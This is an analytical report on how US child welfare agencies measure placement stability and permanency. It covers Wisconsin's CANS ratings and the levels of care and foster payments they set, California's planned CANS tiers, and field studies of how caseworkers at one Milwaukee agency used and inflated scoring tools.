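Suppose a county took three children into care this year. The first spent 100 days in care and never moved, the second spent 200 days and moved once, and the third spent 300 days and moved twice. Together they had three moves in 600 days:

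3 ÷ 600 × 1,000 = 5 moves per 1,000 days.

This is slightly worse than the national rate of 4.48. A child in care for a full year would move about 1.8 times at a rate of 5 and about 1.6 times at a rate of 4.48. ACF divides by days in care because a child's risk of moving depends on how long the child is in care, as the Child Welfare Capacity Building Collaborative's *FAQ* explains. The rate would still be 5 if the first child had moved three times in 100 days and the other two had never moved, although that child's experience would have been far worse.

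The measured rate of moves also depends on what counts as a move. The first move from home into care doesn't count, and ACF leaves out stays of under eight days. In North Carolina, a child who goes from a foster home into residential treatment and then back to a foster home is counted as moving twice, according to NCDHHS's *Placement FAQ's*, even if the child needed the treatment. The federal rate also covers only children who entered care during the 12-month period, so it doesn't include moves in a child's second or third year in care. In fiscal 2025, 20% of the children who left care had spent more than three years there.

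When a child goes home on trial before the case closes, ACF counts at most 30 days of the visit as time in care when measuring permanency. In the FAQ's example, a child spends 280 days in foster care and then 120 days at home on trial. The full 400 days would miss the 12-month deadline, but the adjusted total is 310 days, so the child counts as a success. The adjustment is reasonable because agencies would otherwise have a reason to skip trial visits.

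ACF also adjusts each state's result for factors the state can't control, such as children's ages. In its example, 33.8% of the children entering care in a state reach permanency within a year. If the state has unusually many young children, the adjusted figure is 42.2%, which is better than the national figure. If it has unusually many older children, the adjusted figure is 30.1%, which is worse.

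### The Legal Permanency Status tool

The federal measures describe states, but agencies also have to track individual children. Wisconsin's Department of Children and Families requires them to use the Legal Permanency Status tool for this. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) describes its use at one agency, where the researchers observed meetings and interviewed 20 staff. Specialists called permanency consultants lead a meeting on each child after about five, ten and 15 months in care, and at intervals after that. The team rates the child's placement as good, fair or poor and records the obstacles to permanency. The tool shows where a case stands, so that the agency can judge whether the meetings are helping, but it doesn't predict anything.

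Teams used the tool at all 40 observed permanency meetings, but in 35 they left it until near the end and filled it in because they had to. Eight of the 20 staff found it useful, mainly as a reminder of the 15-month timeline. Thirteen said that the definitions of "good", "fair" and "poor" were ambiguous and that different people could rate the same facts differently. If so, the ratings are unreliable, and a change from "fair" to "good" may mean only that a different team did the rating. Sixteen were indifferent to how the agency used the tool, and one supervisor let the consultants "score it however they like".

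A permanency consultant with 20 years' experience described a placement whose rating changed to "Good" because the court had set a hearing date. It might still take three years to end the parents' rights or arrange a guardianship, and the child would have no permanent home until then. Staff understood the rating as a judgment of the placement, but a court date doesn't indicate how well a child is doing in a home. The rating makes some sense as a measure of legal progress, since a case usually can't finish without a hearing. But staff had little control over that progress, because judges and district attorneys could disregard their recommendations.

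These are the views of 20 people at one agency, and the researchers did not test whether teams gave consistent ratings. A tool that caseworkers find useless might still help the state see which obstacles delay the most cases, which is one reason the state requires it. But if teams rush the form at the end of a meeting, the state's figures will be less reliable too.

The agency's own definition of placement stability was three or fewer moves in the previous 36 months. For a child in care the whole time, that limit is about 2.7 moves per 1,000 days, which is stricter than the national figure. But a child who has moved three times in only 100 days of care also counts as stable, even though that rate, 30 moves per 1,000 days, raises the state's federal rate.

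### What the measures miss

A child who stays in the same home for a year has no moves, whether the home is loving or harmful. ACF tracks maltreatment in foster care separately, as substantiated or indicated reports per 100,000 days in care. ("Indicated" is a finding that some states use alongside "substantiated".) The table shows adjusted results for eight states from the 2026 workbook.

| State | Permanency within 12 months of entry | Re-entry within 12 months | Moves per 1,000 days | Maltreatment in care per 100,000 days |
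|---|---|---|---|---|
| National figure | 35.2% | 5.6% | 4.48 | 9.07 |
| South Carolina | 53.3% | 6.1% | 12.29 | 14.21 |
| Colorado | 53.1% | 8.6% | 3.66 | 11.68 |
| Idaho | 52.9% | 4.8% | 5.00 | 8.52 |
| Utah | 52.0% | 4.5% | 6.22 | 21.40 |
| Wisconsin | 34.8% | 7.9% | 4.44 | 3.82 |
| Rhode Island | 29.1% | 6.9% | 2.99 | 17.45 |
| Michigan | 18.9% | 3.6% | 3.39 | 19.33 |
| Illinois | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.61 | 20.83 |

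Rhode Island has the lowest rate of moves of any state with usable data, but nearly twice the national rate of maltreatment in care. A state can therefore do well on stability and badly on safety in the same federal workbook. The maltreatment rate doesn't show that Rhode Island's foster homes are worse, because states differ so much in which maltreatment reports they substantiate. South Carolina has the highest share of children reaching permanency within a year but also the highest rate of moves, so either figure alone would give a manager the wrong idea of the state.

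Children who leave care quickly may also return to it. One of the seven national outcomes in HHS's *Child Welfare Outcomes 2010–2014* is therefore to shorten the time to reunification "without increasing reentry". Of the 44 jurisdictions with usable data in the 2026 workbook, 17 had re-entry rates worse than the national figure and seven had better ones. Wisconsin was one of the 17. Of the 2,464 children there who left care for parents, relatives or guardians in the year to September 2024, 181 (7.3% before adjustment) returned to care within 12 months.

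The state figures don't show that reaching permanency faster itself causes children to re-enter care. Only four states got more than half of new entrants to permanency within a year, and of these only Colorado had a re-entry rate statistically worse than the national one, though Michigan, one of the slowest states, had one of the lowest re-entry rates. The figures follow different groups of children over different periods. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare similar children who went home sooner and later.

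Re-entry is an incomplete measure of failure. ACF leaves out adopted children, so an adoption that breaks down doesn't count. A return to care after 13 months doesn't count either. If parents maltreat a child again, the case counts only if the child welfare agency removes the child again. A low rate can therefore mean that children went home safely or that the agency has become less willing to remove them.

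In December 2025, ACF offered states a pilot called A Home for Every Child, under which they no longer have to meet set goals on the indicators in their improvement plans. Instead, each participating state works towards having at least one licensed foster home for every child in care and reports its progress monthly. By early May 2026, 19 jurisdictions had joined, according to Youth Villages, a non-profit that provides services to children and families. One was South Carolina, the state where children move most often, which can now build its improvement plan around a different measure. ACF still publishes the old indicators and requires pilot states to choose some measures of safety and permanency as well.

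Child Welfare Monitor's *A Home for Every Child* agrees that the old reviews needed replacing, but objects that the ratio ignores siblings who need one large home and young people who need residential treatment. It also argues that the pilot gives states less reason to protect children from harm. ACF had already written in its bulletin that the ratio does not stop states from placing siblings together or using placements other than foster homes. The ratio is easier to understand than the adjusted indicators, but it measures the supply of homes, and a state can have enough homes while children move often between them.

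### Algorithms built on the new records

Researchers also began building models from the stored data. The 2020 review by Saxena and colleagues covers 50 publications on algorithms for US child welfare, 43 of them peer-reviewed and seven of them agency reports. Twenty-eight of the 50 predicted the risk of future maltreatment, and 15 recommended placements. Five more studied what successful placements had in common, and two matched children with foster parents. Thirty of the 50 used psychometric scales, so much of the information in the models came from ratings that people had made on standard forms.

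Researchers changed their methods after states introduced databases. Between 1985 and 1990, they often used discriminant analysis, which looks for the characteristics that best separate groups, such as children in foster homes and children in institutions. They had little data, and its quality was doubtful because agencies did not collect it in a standard way. After 1995, regression models, which make predictions from a weighted combination of characteristics, became much more common. In all, 28 of the 50 publications used some kind of regression model.

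The state systems probably explain part of this rise, though computers and statistical software also improved in the same period. Actuarial forms are older than SACWIS (Alaska's was evaluated in 1988), but the databases made it far easier to follow up thousands of families. The number of publications is also a poor measure of how agencies used the models, since 23 of the 50 publications described systems that researchers had only proposed.

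Regression fits the typical case best, while the most severe abuse is rare and unusual, so a model can look accurate overall and still do badly on the children in most danger. Saxena and colleagues also found that the models left out much of what happens inside agencies. Only two of the publications they reviewed used agency characteristics, such as location and staff vacancies, and only one used caseworker characteristics, such as caseload and training. Yet the review cites research that links caseworker turnover to unstable placements, and a San Diego County study in which 70% of placement moves resulted from system or policy factors. Without this information, a model can be used to attribute a move only to characteristics of the child, the parents or the foster home, even when a staff shortage or a rule caused it.

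## A needs assessment that sets care levels and payments: the CANS, from the late 1990s

In Wisconsin, caseworkers rate a child in care using the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) and enter the ratings into the state's database. The software uses them to recommend a kind of home and calculate part of the foster parent's monthly payment. John Lyons, an American psychologist, developed the CANS in the 1990s from an earlier scale for the severity of children's psychiatric illness. Although Wisconsin uses it to help set payments, Lyons wanted it to help parents, caseworkers, therapists and teachers agree on what a child needed and plan services together.

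### Ratings that call for action

Lyons later named his approach communimetrics, from communication and measurement. An ordinary psychometric scale for depression combines answers to many overlapping questions, because no single answer measures an unobservable trait well and errors on different questions tend to cancel out. The CANS has one item for depression, one for sleep, one for bullying and so on. It includes an item only if the answer would matter to a service plan, and each rating corresponds to a decision about what to do.

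| Rating | For a need | For a strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence of a need, so no action | A strength at the centre of the plan |
| 1 | Keep watch, or act early to prevent a problem | A strength the plan can use |
| 2 | Act | A possible strength that someone must build up |
| 3 | Act immediately or intensively | No strength found yet |

A high rating is unfavorable on both needs and strengths items. The sum of the ratings means little in this design, because a child with a 2 on sleep and a 2 on bullying has two separate problems that call for different help.

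The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *CANS Desk Guide* (2023) tells workers to rate the past 30 days, so that the form describes the child's present circumstances. The guide calls this window "arbitrary" and lets workers include earlier events when that is in the child's interest. Workers record what the problem is, not why it arose. They must also rate "the child, not the child in services", a rule that matters a good deal when payments depend on the rating. For example, if a girl sleeps well only because of a medicine she must keep taking, her sleep still counts as a need that requires action.

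### How far raters agree

Manuals for the CANS report an average reliability of 0.78 when trainees rate a written case and 0.84 when raters use case records. Trainees usually have to reach 0.70 to be certified. These figures are respectable, but they come from the people who promote the tool. They also share a weakness with the file-reading tests of risk forms, because all the raters work from the same notes. A coefficient for the whole form can also hide disagreement on particular items. Raters easily agree that most children do not set fires, and this agreement raises the figure even if they disagree about whether a boy's temper should be rated 1 or 2.

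Wisconsin requires its raters to recertify every year. In *Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) Assessment Tool*, a page for child welfare staff, the department describes the CANS as a communication tool and tells workers to share the ratings with the child's team and make sure that everybody agrees with them. Lyons meant people to use it this way. But agreement reached through discussion does not show that the ratings are reliable. Testing reliability requires people to rate separately, because in a discussion a persuasive foster father or an experienced therapist may sway the others.

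### Why Wisconsin attached levels and money to it

A 2009 Wisconsin law required the department to write rules that certified foster homes at different levels of care, set up a standard assessment of children's needs, and paid foster parents according to both. Federal reviewers then found that Wisconsin did not meet a number of federal requirements, and the state promised in its improvement plan to finish the new system in early 2011. The department issued the rules as an emergency measure, *Chapter DCF 56* (2011). Their stated purpose was to improve placement stability, safety and permanence by matching children's needs with caregivers' skills. The department wrote in the rule that "substantial research" supported the reliability and validity of the CANS, and that 15 other states already used it statewide.

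Homes have five levels. Level 1 is for relatives and others who already know the child, and level 2 is an ordinary foster home. Levels 3 and 4 are "treatment" homes, whose foster parents need more experience and, under the 2011 rule, more training before a placement: 36 hours for level 3 and 40 for level 4. A level 5 home has staff who work in shifts and stay awake at night.

The rule lists eight uses for the assessment. Communicating the child's needs comes first, and determining supplementary payments comes last.

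### From ratings to a level of need

The department's *Child/Youth Assessed Level of Need* gives the rules for assigning children aged five and over a level from 1 to 6. The software applies these rules without further judgement by the worker.

Levels 1 and 2 are for children who meet none of the conditions for a higher level. Level 1 applies if the agency has found a caregiver who already knows the child, and level 2 applies if it has not. The child's needs do not affect which of the two applies.

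A child reaches level 3 by meeting two conditions. The first is a rating of 2 or 3 on at least one of 13 behavioural and emotional items, such as depression, anxiety, anger control or adjustment to trauma. The second is usually a 2 or 3 on at least one risk behaviour, such as suicide risk, running away, bullying or danger to others. (A 3 on certain other items, such as communication or self-care, also meets it.)

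A child reaches level 4 with both of these and something more serious, such as a 3 on suicide risk or any rating above 0 on fire setting, or with just a single 2 on the medical or physical item. Levels 5 and 6 require several high ratings in both groups, or serious medical needs.

The rules give a lot of weight to danger and supervision. A child rated 3 on both depression and anxiety, but with no risk behaviours and no other high ratings, is at level 2, the level of an ordinary foster home. A child whose only problem is a physical condition rated 2 is at level 4. This may be sensible for deciding how much training and supervision a home needs to provide, but "level of need" is then a misleading name.

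Some of the conditions look odd as written. A child meets the first condition for level 5 with either three needs rated 2 or two needs rated 3. If one of the three needs rated 2 worsens to a 3, the child no longer meets the condition as written. The software may count a 3 as satisfying a requirement for a 2, but elsewhere the published rules use "2 or 3" where either rating counts. The behavioural conditions for a level 5 residential placement are also identical to those for level 6, so the software presumably checks the levels in some fixed order.

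The desk guide says that the level "does not prescribe a placement for a child but makes recommendations". That is accurate for the worker, but the level does restrict which homes can take the child. A foster home may accept a child at or below its own level, but may accept a child above it only if the agency grants an exception and records what extra services the agency will provide. A child below level 5 may not go to a level 5 foster home, except while the agency is planning a move to a less restrictive setting.

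Timing also limits how useful the recommendation is. For a group home or residential centre, the worker must complete the CANS before the placement, except in an emergency. For a foster home, the worker has up to 30 days after the child moves in, so the recommendation can come too late to guide the choice of home. If the level then shows that the match was poor, acting on it means moving the child again, which the system was supposed to prevent.

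An agency can follow a recommendation only if a suitable home has space. According to the Wisconsin Legislative Fiscal Bureau's *Foster Care and Kinship Care Rates* (2021), local people told federal reviewers in 2018 that there was a severe shortage of foster homes, and some said that children went to higher levels of care than they needed because nothing else was available. In one county, staff had reportedly stayed in the office with children who had nowhere to go. Studies in other states have examined whether children do better when agencies follow such recommendations.

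### From ratings to a payment

A foster parent's monthly payment has up to three parts, which the department's *Uniform Foster Care Rate Setting* (2026), the form for setting the rate, adds together:

payment = basic rate + supplement + exceptional payment.

The basic rate in 2026 is $452 for a child under five, $495 from five to 11, $562 from 12 to 14 and $586 from 15 to 18. The exceptional payment covers costs that the other two parts don't, such as extra supervision that keeps a child out of an institution, and agency staff must justify it. The three parts together may not exceed $2,000 a month. These figures come from the department's *Understanding the Uniform Foster Care Rate* (2026).

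The supplement is the part that the CANS determines. Under the instructions on the department's *Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) Foster Care* form, the software adds up the designated items with a rating of 2 or 3 and multiplies the result by a fixed sum:

supplement = (designated items rated 2 or 3) × fixed sum.

The designated items come from most parts of the assessment, including school, strengths, behaviour and health. The areas listed in the 2011 rule include how a child is adjusting to trauma but not the trauma itself, so severe abuse does not raise the payment if the child is coping well.

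The one addition to the payment is $100 when a level 3 or 4 home has a child whose level of need is lower than the home's level, according to *Children's Long-Term Support Program Funding Guidance for Children's Foster Care Services* (Hanna, 2024), a memo from the head of the state's Medicaid division.

### One boy, rated twice

Suppose a ten-year-old boy moves in with foster parents who did not know him before and whose home is certified at level 3. He hits other children, sleeps badly and is behind at school. The worker rates him within the first month and again six months later, when he is much calmer.

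| Item | First rating | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment to trauma | 2 | 1 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Anger control | 3 | 2 |
| Danger to others | 2 | 1 |
| Sleep | 2 | 1 |
| Getting on with other children | 2 | 1 |
| Behaviour at school | 2 | 1 |
| Achievement at school | 2 | 2 |
| Items rated 2 or 3 | 8 | 3 |

All his other ratings are 0 or 1. At first he meets both conditions for level 3, because he has several behavioural needs rated 2 or more and a 2 on danger to others. None of his ratings qualifies him for level 4, and one risk behaviour is too few for level 5. Six months later he is still rated 2 on both depression and anger control, but no risk behaviour is above 1, so he drops to level 2.

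For the payment, assume all eight items are designated and the fixed sum is $30. The $30 is invented, but the other amounts are the real ones for 2026.

| | First rating | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rate, age ten | $495 | $495 |
| Items × $30 | $240 | $90 |
| Home's level above the child's | $0 | $100 |
| Total | $735 | $685 |

The foster parents lose $50 a month because the boy has improved. Without the extra $100 they would lose $150, as foster parents in an ordinary level 2 home would. Those parents don't qualify for the extra $100, and they would have needed an exception to take him in the first place.

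The improvement in his anger from 3 to 2 doesn't change the payment, because the formula counts both ratings equally. It would if the software added the ratings themselves, but the instructions refer to adding up items. Only a drop from 2 to 1 would change the payment, and sensible people are most likely to disagree about that step, since it separates a problem to watch from one to act on. At a fixed $30 per item, if one worker counts three borderline items that another doesn't, their payments differ by $90.

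If the first worker had rated danger to others as 1 and everything else the same, the boy would have had seven counted items, worth $210. He would also have been at level 2 from the beginning, so the foster parents would have received the additional $100. Their payment would have been $805, which is $70 more for a less troubled child. This happens whenever a lower rating on one item lowers the child's level and reduces the payment for counted items by less than $100.

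The software does all this. According to the department's user guide, *Foster Care Rate* (2021), the CANS points appear on the payment page automatically, and entering a new CANS ends the old rate. A rate can last at most six months. If the boy turned 12 in that time, the software would end the rate before his birthday, and his basic rate would rise by $67, more than offsetting the $50 fall in his total payment.

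The Legislative Fiscal Bureau found that 88.6% of cases in February 2021 included a supplement, which averaged $176 a month in level 2 homes, $401 in level 3 and $480 in level 4. 75.6% of cases also included an exceptional payment, which depends on an agency's reasons rather than the formula that sets the supplement. Among foster parents who got one, the average exceptional payment was larger than the average supplement at each of these levels. The Bureau took the frequency of both as a sign that the basic rate might be too low to attract and keep foster parents. If so, some of the ratings and justifications may in effect serve as a general pay rise.

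### The case for paying by need, and the incentive it creates

An alternative is to pay by type of placement, with one rate for relatives, another for foster families and a much higher one for group homes. This is simple and needs no ratings, but two people doing the same work for similar children receive different amounts, and an institution gets its higher rate even for a child who could have managed in a family. Paying by need ties the amount to the child instead. A family that takes in a boy who needs constant supervision can then afford for one parent to work less, which may keep him out of a group home.

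Wisconsin only partly does this. If the boy in the example lived with his grandmother and she held a level 1 certificate, she would receive $384 a month whatever his ratings were, because supplements begin at level 2. In the first month, she would receive $351 less for him than the strangers would.

Because payments depend on need, foster parents who spend six months getting a boy to sleep through the night and stop hitting people are then paid less for continuing the same care. They are also among the people the caseworker asks about him. Few would invent symptoms, but a tired foster mother has a reason to describe last week's tantrum fully, and caseworkers have raised scores to obtain higher payments.

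Private agencies that license some of the homes also have an interest in the ratings, because their administrative payment can depend on the child's level. In the 2021 guide, the software fills in this payment automatically when the child is at level 3 or 4, and sets it to zero at level 2 unless someone enters an amount. An agency supervising the boy's home could therefore lose money when he improves, even while his foster parents get the additional $100. The counties that pay foster parents have the opposite interest, and they employ many of the workers who do the rating. These pressures may partly cancel out overall, but not in any one case, where the result depends on who has more influence over the worker.

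The rule about rating "the child, not the child in services" is a partial remedy. If the boy sleeps only because his foster mother sits with him until midnight, the worker should keep his sleep rating at 2, and the supplement for that item should continue. But the worker has to guess how he would sleep if she stopped, and nobody can check that guess unless she does. Foster parents who disagree with a rating can ask for a new one at any time or appeal through a hearing.

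The extra $100 is another remedy, since it pays for the home's skills and continues when the child's needs fall. A system could go further and pay treatment homes a fixed salary. Foster parents would then lose no income when a child improved, but they would also have less reason to accept the most difficult children, and the state would be back to paying by type of home. Any formula has to trade off paying more for greater needs against not penalizing improvement. A smaller amount per item, a longer delay before cuts or a guaranteed minimum would only change how much of one is given up for the other.

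The payments also make it harder to use the form as Lyons intended. He designed the CANS so that a team could talk frankly about a child, and it works best when nobody loses anything by reporting improvement. The payment formula also relies on the kind of total that his design did not need.

### California's tiers

California adopted the CANS statewide in 2018 for use in meetings of the child, the family and the professionals who work with them. In 2024 its legislature went further than Wisconsin's by passing AB 161 with the state budget. The law replaces rates based on the type of placement with payment tiers based on a child's CANS results. Children with the same needs are meant to get the same tier whether they live with a relative or an unrelated foster family, which removes the gap between the two that remains in Wisconsin.

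California's analysts based the state's tiers on latent class analysis rather than a count of items. This statistical method assumes that a population contains several hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. A computer estimates the size of each group and how common each problem is within it, choosing the values that best explain the ratings on file. Each child is then placed in the group that fits best, and the groups are sorted into tiers.

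An invented example with two groups and two items shows how the last step works. Suppose 70% of children are in group A, where 10% have a problem with anger and 10% with sleep. The other 30% are in group B, where 60% have a problem with anger and 50% with sleep. For each group, multiply its share of children by the chance of the answers observed:

- A child with both problems: A gives 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.007, and B gives 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09. The probability of group B is 0.09 ÷ 0.097, or about 93%.
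- A child with a sleep problem only: A gives 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.063, and B gives 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. Group A is slightly more likely, at 51%.

The second child is almost exactly on the boundary but has to be placed in one group or the other. With tiers, a small difference in ratings can leave the payment unchanged or move it by a whole step, whereas in Wisconsin each counted item adds the same amount.

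This method has an advantage over Wisconsin's formula because it uses combinations of problems that occur together in actual children. It is also harder to manipulate, since a caseworker can't easily tell which rating would move a child up a tier. For the same reason, a foster parent can't easily check the result, whereas anyone can count the 2s and 3s on Wisconsin's form by hand.

The analysis also assumes that each child belongs to a hidden group that can be inferred from the ratings, while the CANS was designed to avoid measuring anything hidden. The groups may still be useful, but evidence that teams find the CANS helpful for planning doesn't show that the tiers are right. The groups also reflect how workers rated children when no tier depended on the ratings. If ratings drift upwards once payments depend on them, the analysts will have to refit the model to ratings that the payments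 have influenced.

AB 161 set 1 July 2027 as the start date for the new tiered rates, so California was still paying caregivers under its older system in December 2026. The new rates cannot begin until the state budget funds them, and the legislature can still postpone them.

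## Four scoring tools in daily use at a Wisconsin agency, studies of 2021 and 2023

Wisconsin's rules set out how to convert CANS ratings into levels of need and payments. Devansh Saxena, a researcher at Marquette University, studied how caseworkers used the ratings at SaintA, a private non-profit in Milwaukee that manages child welfare cases under contract to the state. SaintA, now called Wellpoint Care Network, was then serving about 900 families and 1,300 children. Saxena attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff members between August 2019 and March 2020, and he and his colleagues published the results in 2021. In 15 of the meetings, staff planned services for children whose cases had reached the agency within the past 45 days. The other 40 were consultations on permanency, held later in a case.

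Saxena and Guha's 2023 paper draws on two years of fieldwork, 80 meetings and 20 interviews. Its list of interviewees matches the 2021 list row for row in sex, job title and years of experience, so the two papers almost certainly rest on the same 20 interviews. The later paper adds meetings and a new analysis.

The state required three of the four scoring tools that staff used: a checklist for signs of sex trafficking, the CANS, and the Legal Permanency Status tool, which tracks progress towards a permanent home. The agency developed the fourth, Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei), to help staff think about a child's trauma.

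The 2021 paper draws on interviews with 20 people, and some of its percentages don't match its counts. It twice gives 80% beside a count of 18, which would be 90%, and once gives 75% beside a count of 17, which would be 85%. These errors don't change the overall picture, but they leave some findings uncertain by two people. The interviews were open conversations, and the researchers counted how many people raised each theme, so someone who didn't mention a problem may not have been asked about it.

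### Why staff called the CANS a "rate-setting tool"

Seventeen of the 20 interviewees quickly recognised the CANS as the "rate-setting tool", although setting rates was not its main purpose. Payment also came up at 11 of the 15 planning meetings.

Staff described how caseworkers raised payments to foster parents. A caseworker rated the child, entered the ratings and saw the amount the software produced. If the foster parents thought it was too low, the caseworker changed the ratings until the amount rose. Eighteen of the 20 knew this happened, and ten said new caseworkers learned it from colleagues. It is easy because the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families highlights in teal the items that count towards the payment, and raising one of these from 1 to 2 adds the fixed sum.

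Staff gave several reasons for raising the ratings. One was to keep a child in the same home. Good foster homes were scarce, and some foster parents had given notice because they couldn't afford to continue. Since repeated moves harm children, a caseworker might reasonably think that an inflated rating was less harmful than another move. Eighteen of the 20 also considered the basic rate low and saw raising the ratings as the only convenient way to reach an adequate payment.

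Some of the pressure came from foster parents who wanted more money. One supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 a month for one child and expected the same for the next, whatever that child needed. Another staff member recalled a foster parent describing a child as "more like a $1600 kid". Saxena and Guha report that most foster parents did their best for the children, but that some ran foster care like a business.

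Caseworkers also raised ratings for needs they expected to return. A permanency consultant told the researchers about a child who became severely ill every year around the holidays, so one foster parent had to give up work to care for the child. For the rest of the year, a form covering the past 30 days would miss this. Both papers include the consultant's account, worded differently, but only the 2023 version includes the admission that staff edited the scores in advance. By 2023, the state's guide allowed workers to include earlier events when this was in the child's interest, so some of what staff described as manipulation may have been within the rules.

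Caseworkers had an official alternative, which was to request an exceptional payment for costs that the formula missed. One supervisor said that this would make manipulation unnecessary, but doubted that anyone would think of it until the CANS was almost due. The request also took extra time and needed a supervisor's approval. Two data specialists added that the agency judged caseworkers each year partly on whether they submitted the CANS on time. Lack of time can't fully explain the manipulation, though, since most foster care cases in Wisconsin did include an exceptional payment.

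The people involved disagreed about whether this was wrong. Eight of the 20 did not consider the resulting decisions unethical or unsound. The programme director saw the CANS as a form of policy, and thought staff had always bent policy to make it work for people. Another supervisor said that children were "being exploited for payment". Both could be right about different cases. Although the changes look the same in the database, raising a rating for a carer who will soon have to stop work is easier to defend than raising it to match the payment for the last child.

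### Payments that fell when children improved

Staff also objected that an honest rating cut the payment once a child had become calmer. A supervisor with 13 years' experience said that foster parents who took children to therapy and helped them settle were "punished" for it, and that some received half as much as foster parents who made no effort.

Policymakers had expected payments to decline as good care reduced children's needs. The agency's data specialists showed the researchers several cases in which the payment kept rising, and attributed this to gaming. But some children do get worse, and staff often learn more about a child over time, so a rising payment isn't proof of gaming. Telling these explanations apart would require a second opinion on each child's condition.

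Fourteen of the 20 interviewees said that completing a CANS properly required talking to several people, such as teachers and relatives, but that caseworkers had time to interview only the foster parents. Foster parents were therefore the main source of information about the child, even though their payment depended on the assessment.

### What the altered ratings did next

Caseworkers entered the ratings in eWiSACWIS, the state's case database, where an inflated 2 looks the same as an accurate one. Twelve of the 20 interviewees said that exaggerated ratings of need led to unnecessary services. One case manager described a child in therapy who was asked why he was so sad and said he wasn't.

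Managers also used the ratings to judge whether children were improving. The agency's clinical therapist objected that some children behave worse when they begin therapy because they are facing what happened to them, and the scores did not reflect this. According to the therapist, staff sometimes made decisions because a score had not improved, and the researchers found that trends in the scores affected placements. A caseworker who raised the ratings to protect a placement could therefore make the placement appear to be failing.

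Staff sometimes lowered the ratings too. When the software recommended a residential centre and none had space, they changed the ratings to fit a group home or foster home that did, even if it was poorly equipped for the child. Because staff overstated some children's needs to raise a payment and understated others' to fit a vacancy, the records are harder to correct than if an analyst could try to estimate the average inflation and subtract it. The children with understated needs were probably among the most troubled.

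An audit could show how common this was. A trained outsider could rate a sample of the same children, or an analyst could test whether ratings just above the paying threshold were more common on the teal items than on the others. Neither paper includes such an audit, and the agency couldn't download its own cases from the state database to run one.

The interviews are still good evidence that the practice existed, because staff were describing conduct that reflected badly on them and their colleagues. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happened, since 18 people can know about a practice whether it affects most children or only a few. The 2021 paper also lists the tools each interviewee used, and the CANS is not listed for any of the six permanency staff. At least four of the 18 who described gaming were therefore speaking about a tool that, according to the paper, they did not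 use in their daily work.

### The sex-trafficking checklist

Staff at the agency routinely completed a checklist for foster children over ten, to find those whom someone might be exploiting sexually for profit. It closely matches the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Wisconsin Child Sex Trafficking and Exploitation Indicator and Response Guide* (2017), which the department adapted from a Minnesota flowchart and updated in 2019. The guide sorts warning signs into three groups:

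| Group | Examples | Number needed for a report |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk | Truancy, past physical or sexual abuse, an older partner, unexplained money or possessions, suspected gang membership | 3 |
| High risk | Missing from home at least twice in six months, unexplained injuries, use of hotels for parties or sex | 1 |
| Confirmed | The child reports trading sex for food, shelter or money, or police confirm trafficking | 1 |

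If a child has fewer than three at-risk signs and none in the other groups, staff continue to monitor the child. Otherwise they must make a report. At SaintA, the case went to a specialist unit, the Human Anti-Trafficking Response Team (HART), which assigned the child a new case manager.

A 15-year-old girl in foster care would have three at-risk signs if she used to skip school, her stepfather had beaten her, and she had a 17-year-old boyfriend. Staff would then have to refer her. Two of these signs concern her past and would never go away, and the guide doesn't define how much older an "older" partner must be. Many children in care have a history of truancy or abuse, so they start one or two signs short of the threshold.

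Thirteen of the 20 interviewees found the checklist useful because it drew attention to signs they hadn't considered. A supervisor with 19 years' experience said nobody had been thinking about trafficking when she started. But 15 said it missed context. One case manager had a teenage client with a long-term boyfriend, and colleagues looking at the checklist wondered whether he was her pimp. The case manager knew the girl well and thought a referral would break up a trusting relationship, which helped to protect her. Another supervisor had to refer a 12-year-old boy because of signs the team already knew came from earlier sexual abuse.

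Twelve interviewees said HART didn't have enough staff for the cases it was receiving. A supervisor on the team complained of an influx of unnecessary referrals and said people were using the checklist in settings it wasn't intended for. The department's instructions support the claim about misuse, since they advise people to consult the guide if they already have concerns that someone is trafficking a child, whereas SaintA used it routinely for everyone over ten.

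The difference matters because a larger share of referrals are false alarms when fewer of the children are victims. As a hypothetical example, suppose the checklist flags 80% of trafficked children and 20% of the others. If one child in five is a victim, as might be true of children whom staff are already worried about, half the children referred will be victims. If one in 50 is, as might be true in routine screening, only about 8% will be. The 2021 paper doesn't report how many children SaintA referred or how many proved to be victims.

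One argument for accepting many false alarms is that a missed victim may suffer continuing abuse, and children often don't disclose it. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families acknowledges that its own figures probably understate the number of cases. It also requires CPS to screen in every report of known or suspected sex trafficking, according to its page *Wisconsin Anti-Human Trafficking*. But a specialist team of fixed size has less time for each victim when it also has to assess many children who are not victims. SaintA could have eased this problem by letting HART advise on a referral before taking over the case, so that a child who turned out to be safe kept the same case manager.

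### The seven-domain trauma tool

The staff liked 7ei much better. It is based on trauma-informed care, in which professionals consider what has happened to a person and how it affects their behaviour now. At each planning meeting and permanency consultation, the team discussed a child and family under seven headings and scored each heading.

| Domain | What the team considers |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | Which harmful experiences the child has had |
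| Impact | How they affect the child's ability to function |
| Perspective shift | Whether the adults see the link between the trauma and the child's behaviour |
| Regulation | What makes the child lose control, and what would help |
| Relationships | Whether the child is building strong relationships |
| Reason to be | The child's sense of identity, purpose and belonging |
| Caregiver capacity | Whether the adults caring for the child understand their role and have support |

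Supervisors follow the scores over time. If a child's score for regulation falls, for example, they consult a clinical supervisor and agree on what to do. The scores don't lead automatically to a service, a placement or a payment. The agency trained only one person on each team in the scoring rules, so that the others could concentrate on the discussion. Its leaders refused to combine the seven scores into one index because they thought staff were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to a single figure.

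Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said 7ei gave them a fuller view of the child, and 17 liked that it encouraged the team to think of solutions. A supervisor explained that talking about a child's relationships often led the team back to earlier events and to something they could do about them. But 11 interviewees said it added to an already heavy workload, and some pointed out that a judge or district attorney could still oppose a return home after a family had done everything the team suggested.

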